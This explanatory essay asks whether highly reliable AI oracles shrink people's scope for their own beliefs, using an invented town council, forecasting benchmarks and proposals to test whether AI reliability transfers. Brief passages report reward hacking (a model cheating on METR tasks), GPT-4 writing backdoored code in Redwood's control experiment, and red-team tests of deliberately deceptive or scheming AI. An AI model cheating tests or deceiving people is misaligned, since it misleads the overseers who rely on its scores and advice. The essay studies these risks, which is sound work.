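# Can AI systems that are more reliable than humans reduce the scope for people to form their own beliefs?

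## The question and the terms it needs

People take most of what they believe from more knowledgeable people, such as doctors and engineers, and from sources such as newspapers and reference books. AI systems that answer questions are now among these sources. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what would happen to people's own thinking if such a system became more reliable than any human. They disagree in particular about what would happen if an AI that had earned trust on questions with known answers then answered questions about ethics or the distant future, where nobody can check its answers.

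In an invented town, the council has consulted an AI before each budget for six years. It asks what road repairs will cost, how much business tax will come in, and how many cars will cross the river bridge on a weekday in March. The town's treasurer and traffic engineer forecast the same things, and the AI has been more accurate year after year. The council now wants to charge people for driving into the centre. It asks the AI whether the charge is fair, given that it falls hardest on an outlying estate with one bus an hour. It also asks what the town will need in forty years, because a second bridge would need a site. The AI answers both questions as fluently as it answered the one about road repairs. It says the charge is fair, but a councillor who grew up on the estate disagrees.

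### The terms, applied to the town

The council's AI is an *oracle*, meaning an AI that people use only to answer questions. It doesn't set budgets or close roads, and the councillors keep all their votes. This restriction is useful because it separates changes in people's beliefs from changes in their formal powers.

*Epistemic reliability* is how often a source's answers in a given field are true or, where the source gives probabilities, how close those probabilities come to what happens. A source can be reliable in one field and not in another, so six years of good answers about traffic do not by themselves show that it is reliable about drains, let alone fairness.

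*Calibration* is the match between a source's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the AI gave fifty repairs an 80 per cent chance of finishing within budget and forty of them did, its confidence at that level was about right. A calibrated source can still know very little. If three repairs in ten overrun, a clerk who gives every repair a 30 per cent chance of overrunning will be well calibrated in the long run, but won't help anyone decide which repair to worry about.

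A question is *checkable* if someone can establish the answer without relying on the AI, and soon enough to score the forecast. The bridge question is checkable because a counter on the road records the traffic. This independence from the AI is easy to lose. If the town scrapped its counters to save money and took its traffic figures from the AI, the question would stop being checkable, although nothing about the bridge had changed.

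The council's two new questions are *uncheckable*, which means that they have no independent answer to score against, or none in time to be useful. What the town will need in forty years has an answer, but it will arrive long after the council has spent the money. Fairness is a different case. No counter measures it, and people who disagree about the charge would mostly disagree about how to mark the AI's answer too. (Parts of the fairness question are perfectly checkable, such as how many households on the estate own a car, or what the charge would take out of a care worker's weekly pay.)

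*Deference* is believing something because a source says so, without settling it by one's own reasoning. Voting the AI's way is not enough, because the councillor might vote for the charge to keep her party together and still think it unfair. Some philosophers use the word more loosely. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a user as deferring when she adds the AI's output to her own reasons, and contrasts this with the stricter view that an authority's verdict should replace those reasons. The councillor *overrides* the AI if she keeps or adopts an answer that differs from the AI's.

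### Four kinds of scope

"Scope for one's own beliefs" covers several things, and a person can have some of them without the others. Much of the disagreement about AI becomes confused when people treat them as the same thing.

One is *rational room*, which is how far a person's own reasoning can rationally change what she believes. Suppose the councillor calculates a figure for the bridge that is two thousand cars above the AI's. Given the record, her most sensible response may be to suspect her own sums. If so, she has almost no rational room on that question, however carefully she reasons.

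Two other terms are the *practice* of reasoning, meaning whether a person reasons at all, and the *ability* to reason, meaning whether she still could if the AI went down or gave a plainly odd answer. The last term is the *weight* that other people give to her dissent.

An AI could reduce any of these while leaving others unchanged. A treasurer who calculates the tax receipts by hand every spring, out of pride, and then enters the AI's figure in the budget keeps his practice and his ability but has hardly any rational room left. If the AI's record on traffic is no evidence about fairness, the councillor has as much rational room as ever for her own view of the charge, but with forty items on the agenda she might never form one. She could also reason well and be right, but her colleagues might move to the next item because they recall that the last nine people to contradict the AI were wrong.

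The four also differ in how much they depend on whether she chooses to accept or ignore the AI. Practice is largely up to her. She can't expand her rational room by ignoring the AI, because refusing to look at its record doesn't make that record weaker evidence. Her ability depends on years of earlier choices, including some made by the town, such as whether to hire another traffic engineer when the present one retires. How much weight her dissent carries is entirely up to other people.

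All of this can happen without anyone forbidding anything. The council can keep its public meetings and free votes, and each step can be sensible on its own because it saves an engineer's salary or shortens a debate that the AI would have won. *Project ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a further pressure in the same direction. Until now, it argues, people have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If AI became capable enough for people to hand over their decisions, their own beliefs and habits of thought could get much worse without reducing their influence. Forethought is unsure how much that incentive has mattered, but finds it hard to rule out that it mattered a good deal. A council that consults an oracle still makes its own decisions, strictly speaking, but if it always votes for the oracle's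 answer, it has come close to handing them over.

### Dependence is old

People depended on those who knew more long before AI, and the classic philosophical treatment of this dependence makes it look unavoidable. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, and that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, gives an idea of the scale by noting that reading all of Wikipedia, day and night, would take a little under 33 years.

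Hardwig considers a doctor who has evidence for a claim and a patient who has none, but who has good reason to believe that the doctor has made the inquiry that would produce it. Hardwig argues that the patient then has good reason to believe the claim, even if he could never carry out the inquiry, could not judge its merits, and might not understand it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and they would be more irrational the more the society knew.

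The patient can raise an objection, possibly a decisive one, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it is sound. So he may have to accept that his objection fails even though it still seems good to him. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", and that anyone who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would end up with crude, untested and therefore irrational beliefs. In the terms above, human experts had taken away most people's rational room on most technical questions long before anyone could ask an AI.

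Hardwig holds that the patient's reasons are evidence only that the doctor knows what she is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Most epistemologists count testimony as evidence, and Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disagrees with Hardwig. Almassi argues that if we reject the no-evidence thesis, we can still accept that experts depend on each other without the paradoxical consequences. The dispute matters for the councillor because, if testimony is evidence, the councillor can weigh it against other evidence, including their own.

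Hardwig also allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When experts disagree and nobody can rank them, he thought the layperson should suspend judgement or admit to having no rational basis for any belief on the matter. He limited his argument to propositions for which there is evidence. That includes the claim about the bridge, but it includes the claim about the fairness of the charge only on some views of ethics.

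### What an AI could change

Humans depend on one another's expertise. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Some 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data for it, to isolate 47 events of the kind they were after. Many of the authors, he reports, would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Even experts are laypeople for much of their working day. The town's traffic engineer relies on her doctor for advice about her heart, and the doctor relies on her judgment about the bridge. Hardwig could say that he chose where to establish his intellectual autonomy, because a person with enough talent and patience can become the expert in some field. An AI that was more reliable than people in every field would not depend on anyone in this way, and would leave people no field in which to make that choice.

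A single source also weakens the ordinary way of checking experts, which is to ask other experts. Hardwig's patient asks several physicians which cardiologist is best. If they all consult the same AI, he has heard only one independent opinion. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, warn of a similar problem across whole societies. When most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, they may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways. They also describe a possible scenario in which people depend completely on AI for expertise in fields that humans can no longer follow.

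The money and time it takes to get an answer are discussed less often, though they may matter as much. When a second opinion meant hiring a consultant and waiting three months, the council had to work out the smaller questions for itself. An answer that arrives in seconds, at any hour, for almost no money removes the main reason most people had for doing that work. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI's features let people offload thinking in a way that differs in kind from what earlier technologies allowed.

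An AI also gives the same answer to everyone. A traffic engineer's mistaken idea about roundabouts harms one town, but if an AI's advice about fairness is mistaken, the mistake reaches every council that asks. The councils then lose the chance to notice that a neighbouring town decided differently and got better results.

### Two opposed expectations

Many people who study the subject expect AI to make true beliefs easier to acquire, perhaps enormously so. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives two reasons. AI will think more cheaply and quickly than humans, so people can reach conclusions that would otherwise take too much work, and it can know more than any human, so knowledge now confined to specialists can reach others who need it. Forethought imagines tools that provide forecasts on demand as good as those of the best human forecasters, and tools that show the track record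 of anyone making a claim. Marchal and colleagues add that an AI could mediate between a layperson and a professional by translating jargon, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask. If they are right, the councillor gains scope to form her own beliefs. Instead of taking the traffic engineer's model on trust, she can examine it with an AI's help before the meeting and raise an objection that the engineer has to answer.

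The opposite expectation is that people will have nothing left to work out. Forethought lists this under "the bad", among harms that nobody intends, and calls it epistemic dependence. People who increasingly outsource their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically for themselves. Marchal and colleagues see a subtler loss if the AI starts solving problems that its users have not yet put into words, since noticing a gap in one's own knowledge is also a skill that could weaken. Unlike many of the other dangers on Forethought's list, such as plausible rubbish, fabricated evidence and propaganda, dependence does not require the AI to produce falsehoods. It could well get worse as the AI gets better, because people stay more alert when a source is often wrong.

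Forethought thinks AI could make a society's grasp of the truth better or worse, and that the change will probably be large. People with better tools for reasoning are better at recognising which tools are good, so an early change in either direction tends to compound. In the past, this compounding was limited because continued improvement or decline took human effort, and because people had time to adapt to each new technology. Forethought suspects that cheap automated labour will make the need for human effort less of a limit, and that change will come too fast for people to adapt.

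Both expectations could come true in the same town, since one concerns how accurate people's beliefs are and the other concerns who does the reasoning. Forethought describes a good outcome as one where finding out the truth is easier than lying, and where most people's picture of the world is close to accurate. A council that took every answer from a truthful oracle might meet that standard while its members reasoned less each year. If the answers were true, whether this was a loss would depend on the value of thinking for oneself, which greater accuracy can't settle.

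When a question is uncheckable, it is also hard to tell whether an AI's answers are true. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* treats making AI better at finding the truth and getting people to trust it the right amount as separate tasks. A council can adjust its trust in a traffic forecast every March, but it gets no such correction on questions of fairness. Forethought points out that where it is hard to say what counts as good, people could adopt a system that does not track the truth and be unable to tell. The researcher Carl Shulman is more hopeful. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he predicted that honest AI would make reliable answers possible for much of what is now treated as subjective judgement, including philosophy, and that AIs trained by rival parties for predictive accuracy would give the same answer. He thought the cumulative effect would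 be either much better or much worse than today, and his best guess was that it "comes out hugely in favour of improved epistemology". If he is right, the councillor will one day find that her own party's AI and the other party's AI both call the charge fair, and she will have to decide how much weight to give her own disagreement.

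## How an AI can be shown to be more reliable than people

The council trusts its AI about the bridge because someone wrote down the forecasts before the results came in. To claim that the AI is more reliable than the traffic engineer, the council also needs a rule for scoring both, enough questions for luck to even out, and a scorer it trusts.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual scoring rule is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. The bolder forecast is riskier, because if the event doesn't happen it scores 0.81 and the more cautious one scores 0.36. Answering 0.5 to every question guarantees a score of 0.25.

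Squaring the distance gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose the traffic engineer thinks a repair has a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time. If she announces a probability q, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest when q is 0.7. Rounding up to sound decisive or down to cover herself would increase it. If the penalty were the plain distance, she would minimise her expected penalty by announcing 1.

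The Brier score, where lower is better, also reflects the difference between calibration and knowledge. The clerk who gives every repair a 30 per cent chance of overrunning, in a town where three in ten do, scores 0.21 on average. A colleague who can tell which three will overrun, and gives those a 90 per cent chance and the rest 10 per cent, scores 0.01. Her forecasts are far more useful, even though she is worse calibrated because the repairs she puts at 90 per cent overrun every time.

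A score means little unless it is compared with others on the same questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones. Even a fair comparison can depend on very few events. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with exceptional records, compared its forecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for the forecasters and 0.101 for the market, where lower is better, assuming that the Democrat wins a race in Alaska that was still too close to call. In Iowa, the forecasters gave the eventual winner a 52 per cent chance and the market gave him 43 per cent, for scores of 0.23 and 0.32. That race accounts for more than a third of the gap between the averages.

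### What a clean record proves

When questions have clear right and wrong answers, we can calculate what to infer from a perfect record. Suppose an AI gets a fraction e of the questions in a large pool wrong. The chance that it makes no mistakes on n questions drawn at random from that pool is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 questions, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if the AI answers all 300 correctly, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. For n questions all answered correctly, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

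This limit falls slowly. Thirty correct answers only put the error rate below about 10 per cent, and showing that an AI errs less than once in 10,000 questions would take 30,000 correct answers, each checked against one that someone had established independently. If the council scored three forecasts a year for six years, and all 18 came close enough to count as right, the AI could still be wrong about one time in six. The limit is higher than that because the forecasts aren't independent. When the price of asphalt goes up, every repair estimate goes wrong together.

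The limit holds only for questions from the same pool. It doesn't hold if the vendor picked the 300 questions or has since replaced the AI with a new version. The pool included no questions about fairness, so the council needs some other basis for trusting the AI on that.

### How AI compares with human forecasters

Forecasting is a good way to compare people with AI because nobody knows the answers when the test begins. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) says this is the main way FutureEval, its continuing comparison of the two, protects against an AI having seen the answers in training.

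The most careful comparison is between a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus asked 173 bots 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and asked the Pros 99 of the same questions. It hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Metaculus compares the teams by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened, and a negative score means that the bots did worse.

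| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The table shows that a large human lead disappeared within about a year. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1 per cent less. The newest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would turn up about 94 times in 100, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good. In the spring, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest lead for either side would fit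 the data.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting contests. Half of the overall score comes from questions that a program generates from datasets such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from prediction markets and similar platforms, where more of the questions concern one-off events. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. A Brier score of B converts to 100 × (1 − √B), so a Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70.

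In early July 2026 the superforecasters still held first place on ForecastBench with a score of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company whose own model came fourth with 67.7. Later that month the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that parity would arrive in November.

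The human half of the comparison is the problem. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores statistically for difficulty. By August 2026 only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, though together these count as much as their 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so sooner or later one will beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute itself concedes that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

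On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the previous Cup, an AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

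However, the Cup is a poor test of who forecasts best. It covers only about four months, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. Points go to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen. Trading profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, but traders who lose money don't usually make the news.

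Whether AI is "more reliable than people" therefore depends on which people. On questions that resolve within months, a team of ten professionals forecasts about as well as the best AI systems, but most individuals do worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median forecast from members of the public fell from second place on its leaderboard to 22nd in a year. The councillor's forecasts are presumably closer to the public's than to the professionals', so on short-range questions she already has reason to defer to a good AI forecaster, unless she has information that it lacks.

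### Where people still lead

Wilson notes that four of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot in the summer round. Nine had done so in the spring. The Pros also did better that spring on yes-or-no questions (63 questions) and multiple-choice questions (9), while the bots did better on questions that asked for a number (21). Metaculus advises against reading much into these differences because there were so few questions of each kind.

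AI systems are more clearly weak at *conditional* forecasts, such as what would happen to traffic if the council brought in the charge. Councils mostly need this kind of forecast because they are choosing between policies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought that AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

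Nobody has properly compared AI and human forecasts over periods of years, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement is still slightly better over those periods. His opinion is a little more credible because his employer sells AI forecasts.

Price may matter more to the council than any of these differences. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, whereas one of the AI companies charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an AI could replace superforecasters almost everywhere even if its forecasts were slightly worse.

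### How a record can mislead

An AI can look reliable because it has already seen the answers. If a developer tests a model on last year's election, the result may be in its training data or in a news article that someone updated after the vote. Developers like such *backtests* because they can rerun old questions to see which changes help, but backtests are much weaker evidence than live forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), as late as spring 2026 every outside claim that bots matched the best humans relied on questions that had already resolved. Bots and the best humans have since scored nearly the same in live rounds, so the claims may only have been premature, but nobody could have known that from the backtests.

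Live testing is slow. A system appears on the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after its developer submits it, and by then the developer may be selling a newer one.

An AI's live record can also partly reflect other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that anchors its forecasts to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to the news. If so, part of its score comes from the traders' accuracy, and it would do well for as long as they did. A council that consulted it as a check on the market would not be getting an independent forecast.

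Outside forecasting, someone usually has to write the answer key, and it can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems in which automated tests decide whether an AI's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowered the models' scores. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which raised their scores.

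Errors in answer keys become a bigger problem as AI improves. When a student's answer differs from the key, the key is usually right. If the AI is better than the people who wrote the key, the mistake could well be theirs, and finding out takes an expert who is willing to check the disputed answer line by line. If nobody rechecks the key, the AI will lose marks for correct answers wherever the key is wrong.

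An AI can also score well on a test by cheating instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how it chose to score the attempts in which the model had cheated.

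### Who keeps the score

Many of the organizations that publish these scores have a stake in them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and Lightning Rod sells a model. OpenAI audits benchmarks on which its own products compete. Their figures may still be accurate, but a council can't rerun the tests, so it has to rely on what others report.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed that institutions check whether AI systems are truthful. Some bodies would certify systems before release, and others would rule on statements that people challenged. AI systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty, which would only require an AI to say what it believes. Judging honesty means working out what an AI believes, and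 an honesty rule would also reward developers for building systems that sincerely believed convenient falsehoods.

Readers of the paper objected that certified truthfulness could come to mean agreement with the certifier. One of them imagined prestigious official bodies training AI to be "truthful" when in practice this meant repeating the party line. People would then be worse off than with an AI that talked obvious nonsense, because they would have learned to ignore the nonsense but would believe the party line if it was certified. The paper acknowledges that political interests could capture the evaluators.

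Another reader pointed out that a certifier that never states a falsehood still has a lot of discretion, because it chooses which statements to examine, which experts to ask and how literally to read a sentence. He complained that a fact-checking site had read a sweeping claim by Donald Trump strictly and a similar one by Joe Biden loosely. One reply in defence of the paper was that the two claims were worded differently, and that a more precise procedure could assess each possible meaning separately. Another was that a few bad rulings prove little, because a certifier should be judged on its record over all statements, including the easy ones, and compared with whatever people would otherwise rely on.

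That second answer works well for checkable questions. If a certifier approved an AI that kept getting the bridge question wrong, readings from the counter on the road would show that both were wrong. But where the certifier's verdict is the only answer key, the AI's score measures how often it agrees with the certifier, and adding more questions can't make it a measure of truth. Having the AI hedge on controversial questions doesn't solve this, because people also disagree about which questions are controversial.

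Carl Shulman and Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *Truthful AI*, instead propose using several certifiers who distrust one another. Auditors with opposing politics would each train or test their own system and see whether the answers converged. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman illustrates the problem with someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a recommendation that suits OpenAI. A rival's system has no such reason to favour the company, so the same advice from that system would be more credible. He also expects that an honest AI built by conservatives would tell those who distrust vaccines that this distrust was harming their own side.

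Agreement between the systems counts as evidence to the extent that they would make different mistakes. Suppose two systems each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on a wrong answer only 1 per cent of the time, and about 99 in 100 of the answers they agree on will be right. If they make the same mistakes because they share a source, they will always agree and still be wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the second audit adds nothing. Using auditors with opposed politics helps with political errors, because the two would lean in opposite directions, but it doesn't help with errors in training data that both systems share or with unquestioned assumptions that both parties hold.

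According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have already made a shared error of this kind by underestimating the speed of AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts think this is just a run of correlated bad luck, while others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates doesn't work in this field. Either way, anyone who took the agreement between human and AI forecasters as confirmation would have been misled.

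Cost makes the problem worse. Jeffrey Liang told Hindustan Times that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the bot that won the Metaculus Cup. A political party could easily afford that. But bots like his use large language models that a few companies have trained at enormous expense, and few auditors could afford to train one of that size from scratch. The council's two parties could each commission an auditor and receive reports with the same findings about the AI, without realising that both auditors had built their systems on the same model.

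## Whether trust carries over to questions that cannot be checked

The council has six years of scores for its AI on traffic, repairs and tax, and none on fairness. If the councillors accept the AI's answer that the charge is fair, they are relying on how well it did on other questions. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Wherever people could check the AI's answers, it was right more often than they were.
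2. The same abilities and motives produce its answers to questions that nobody can check.
3. So it is probably right more often than people on those questions too.

People who trust someone's judgment on one subject often come to trust it on others. A family whose lawyer did good work on a will might ask her about a boundary dispute, and later about whether to forgive an uncle. Her record is good evidence that she will be right about the boundary, but much weaker evidence that she will be right about the uncle.

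### Testing the three steps

The first step is usually overstated. The council has checked its AI on three subjects, a small part of what it could have checked. Even the best AI forecasters have matched professionals only on questions that resolve within months.

In the second step, "motives" only means whatever the AI's training rewarded. The abilities probably overlap, since forecasting traffic and judging whether the charge is fair both require careful reading, arithmetic and noticing figures that conflict. But judging the charge also requires some way of weighing the estate's loss against the town's gain, which forecasting traffic does not. The motives may overlap less. A developer can reward accurate traffic forecasts because it can check them against later traffic counts. It can't check verdicts on fairness in the same way, so it has to reward something other than their truth, such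 as the approval of the people who rate the answers.

The third step could fail even if the second is true, because abilities that are enough for one question may not be enough for another. A model that predicts tomorrow's weather very well is little use for predicting the weather on a particular afternoon two months away. However, the conclusion only compares the AI with people, and people have the same problem. Nobody has ever checked the councillor's opinions about fairness either. If a lack of feedback makes the AI's answers worse, it has presumably made hers worse too, so the AI could lose a good deal of accuracy and still be more accurate than she is.

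A longer record of success on the same kind of question is weak evidence that an AI's reliability carries over to questions that cannot be checked. Suppose the councillor is unsure whether the AI's reliability extends to fairness. It would have forecast the bridge traffic well in either case, so another year of good traffic forecasts shouldn't make her more confident that it does. Success on tax law, medical diagnosis and medieval history would be better evidence, because it would make it more likely that some general ability lay behind the AI's answers. The best evidence would come from questions that resemble the fairness question, but ones with known answers may be hard to find.

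### How likely transfer has to be

The councillor doesn't need to be sure of transfer before deferring makes sense. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each question has a yes-or-no answer and that she gets 60 per cent of them right on her own. The AI gets 95 per cent right if its reliability transfers, and a fraction *a* if it doesn't. If the chance of transfer is *p*, she can expect the AI to be right with probability 0.95*p* + *a*(1 − *p*). This is more than 0.60 when

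*p* > (0.60 − *a*) / (0.95 − *a*).

The table gives the chance of transfer above which she would do better to defer, and the corresponding threshold for someone who is right 80 per cent of the time.

| AI's accuracy if reliability doesn't transfer | Threshold for a person who is 60% accurate | Threshold for a person who is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 67% |
| 40% | 36% | 73% |
| 20% | 53% | 80% |

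If the AI does no worse than a coin toss when transfer fails, the councillor should defer even if she thinks transfer is unlikely. If it is right only 20 per cent of the time when transfer fails, she should defer only if she thinks transfer is more likely than not. Accuracy could be this low on yes-or-no questions if the AI's errors all leaned the same way. For example, an AI that had learned to please raters who never take the bus might be repeatedly wrong about the estate. So two people could agree about the chance of transfer and still disagree about deferring, because one expects failure to produce random errors and the other expects bias.

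Deferring also carries a risk that the averages don't show. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and the chance of transfer is 60 per cent. Over 100 questions, the councillor can expect 65 right answers if she defers and 60 if she doesn't. But if transfer is all or nothing, deferring will give her either 95 right answers or 20, and the same goes for every other council that defers.

The calculation assumes she takes either her own answer or the AI's, without combining them. It also needs values for *a* and *p*, which nobody can get by scoring the AI on uncheckable questions. The two best-developed proposals for showing that reliability transfers therefore try to show this indirectly.

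### Shulman's proposal: test the rules of reasoning

Carl Shulman would test the AI's methods of reasoning on questions with known answers, then apply the methods that pass to questions without known answers. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he starts with whether a newspaper article is misleading, which looks like a matter of opinion. An article can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. But a researcher can measure part of how misleading it is by choosing related questions with definite answers, such as what government statistics show about wheat production in Iowa, and testing whether the article leaves readers with false beliefs about them.

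Shulman's next step is to write rules for good reasoning in ordinary language. The AI company Anthropic already trains its models with written rules about behaviour, using an AI to judge which of two responses follows a rule better. Shulman would use the same method for rules such as "consider whether you would conclude this if the political sides were swapped" or "state your hypothesis before looking at the data". Researchers could then measure how much each rule improves an AI's accuracy on questions with known answers. He wants the rules to be as few and simple as possible, because a large enough rulebook could list the desired answer to every question.

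Shulman's evidence that such rules can matter a lot comes from science. He says only around half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which they accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Shulman says these studies replicate about as well as they should. He acknowledges that this could change if all journals adopted the system, because researchers who could no longer massage their data might start inventing it.

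Researchers would then test the rules by training an AI to deceive people while obeying all of them. If it succeeds, the rules have a gap. Shulman cites an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors. The experiment tested procedures for getting correct programs without letting a backdoor through, which helped but weren't perfect. He hopes for rules so strict that an AI can follow them while telling the truth but not while deceiving people. With such rules, it would no longer matter much whether the AI wanted to deceive anyone.

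The last test is whether an AI given only what people knew in 1900 could anticipate later discoveries such as quantum mechanics. If the rules passed, people would apply them to philosophy and politics. Shulman expects this to work because bad moral arguments have often rested on bad reasoning or false claims about the world. For example, people once argued that women should be barred from a profession because they didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, the ban would have been unnecessary.

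Shulman himself points out that the historical tests are seriously limited by the small number of independent cases. A developer can generate millions of games of Go for an AI to learn from, but there is only one history of physics and one world economy. Historical events are also connected, so correcting an AI's forecasts about quantum mechanics in effect gives it a hint about nuclear weapons. Data on the love lives of 100 million people would contain far more independent cases, but success there would show little about how well the AI can forecast wars or recessions.

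Even if an AI anticipated all of 15 independent discoveries, its error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 18 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. These would also all be questions that people eventually answered, so they may be a poor sample of the questions that philosophers still argue about.

The rules might also work differently in ethics. A rule against trusting gut reactions would probably improve an AI's forecasts of repair costs. But some philosophers think our reactions to particular cases are the main evidence in ethics, so in their view following the same rule there would mean discarding that evidence. Testing the rule on repair costs can't show whether they are right.

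### Finnveden's proposal: work outwards from short-range forecasts

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden proposes a scheme that covers only forecasting and divides it by how long the answer takes to arrive. When the wait is short, some AI systems write questions about tomorrow's news, others forecast the answers, and others grade the forecasts using the next day's paper. This produces so much data that the forecasting systems can learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

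Forecasts of one to twelve months produce too little data for that, but enough to compare ways of reasoning. Researchers would instruct different systems to use different strategies, check that they did, and then train models on the strategies that worked best. Forecasts of more than a year have no outcomes to train on, so developers have to rely on human feedback. Finnveden would use the one-to-twelve-month forecasts to learn what feedback to give, by seeing which kinds of argument tend to be right and which ways of working with an AI lead people to accurate forecasts.

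He wants people to be able to understand the lessons from this laboratory. "Arguments from analogy tend to work badly" is a useful lesson because someone making a forty-year forecast can ask whether the reasons behind it still apply. If the researchers learn only that a certain 100,000-word prompt gives good results, and nobody knows why, they can't tell when it will stop working.

The laboratory would also have a team make an AI as subtly misleading as it could, and researchers would see whether people who took its advice noticed. If people ended up with terrible medium-range forecasts, Finnveden thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead us about the long range, and probably about the short range in rare, high-stakes situations.

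Like Shulman, he would test AI on the past, ideally with models trained on nothing from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. As with any backtest, later news can leak into old pages. For cutoffs more than a century ago, there is also too little old text to train a capable model, so another AI would have to write more of it. Because that AI would have been trained on later history, the text it writes might reveal what happened next.

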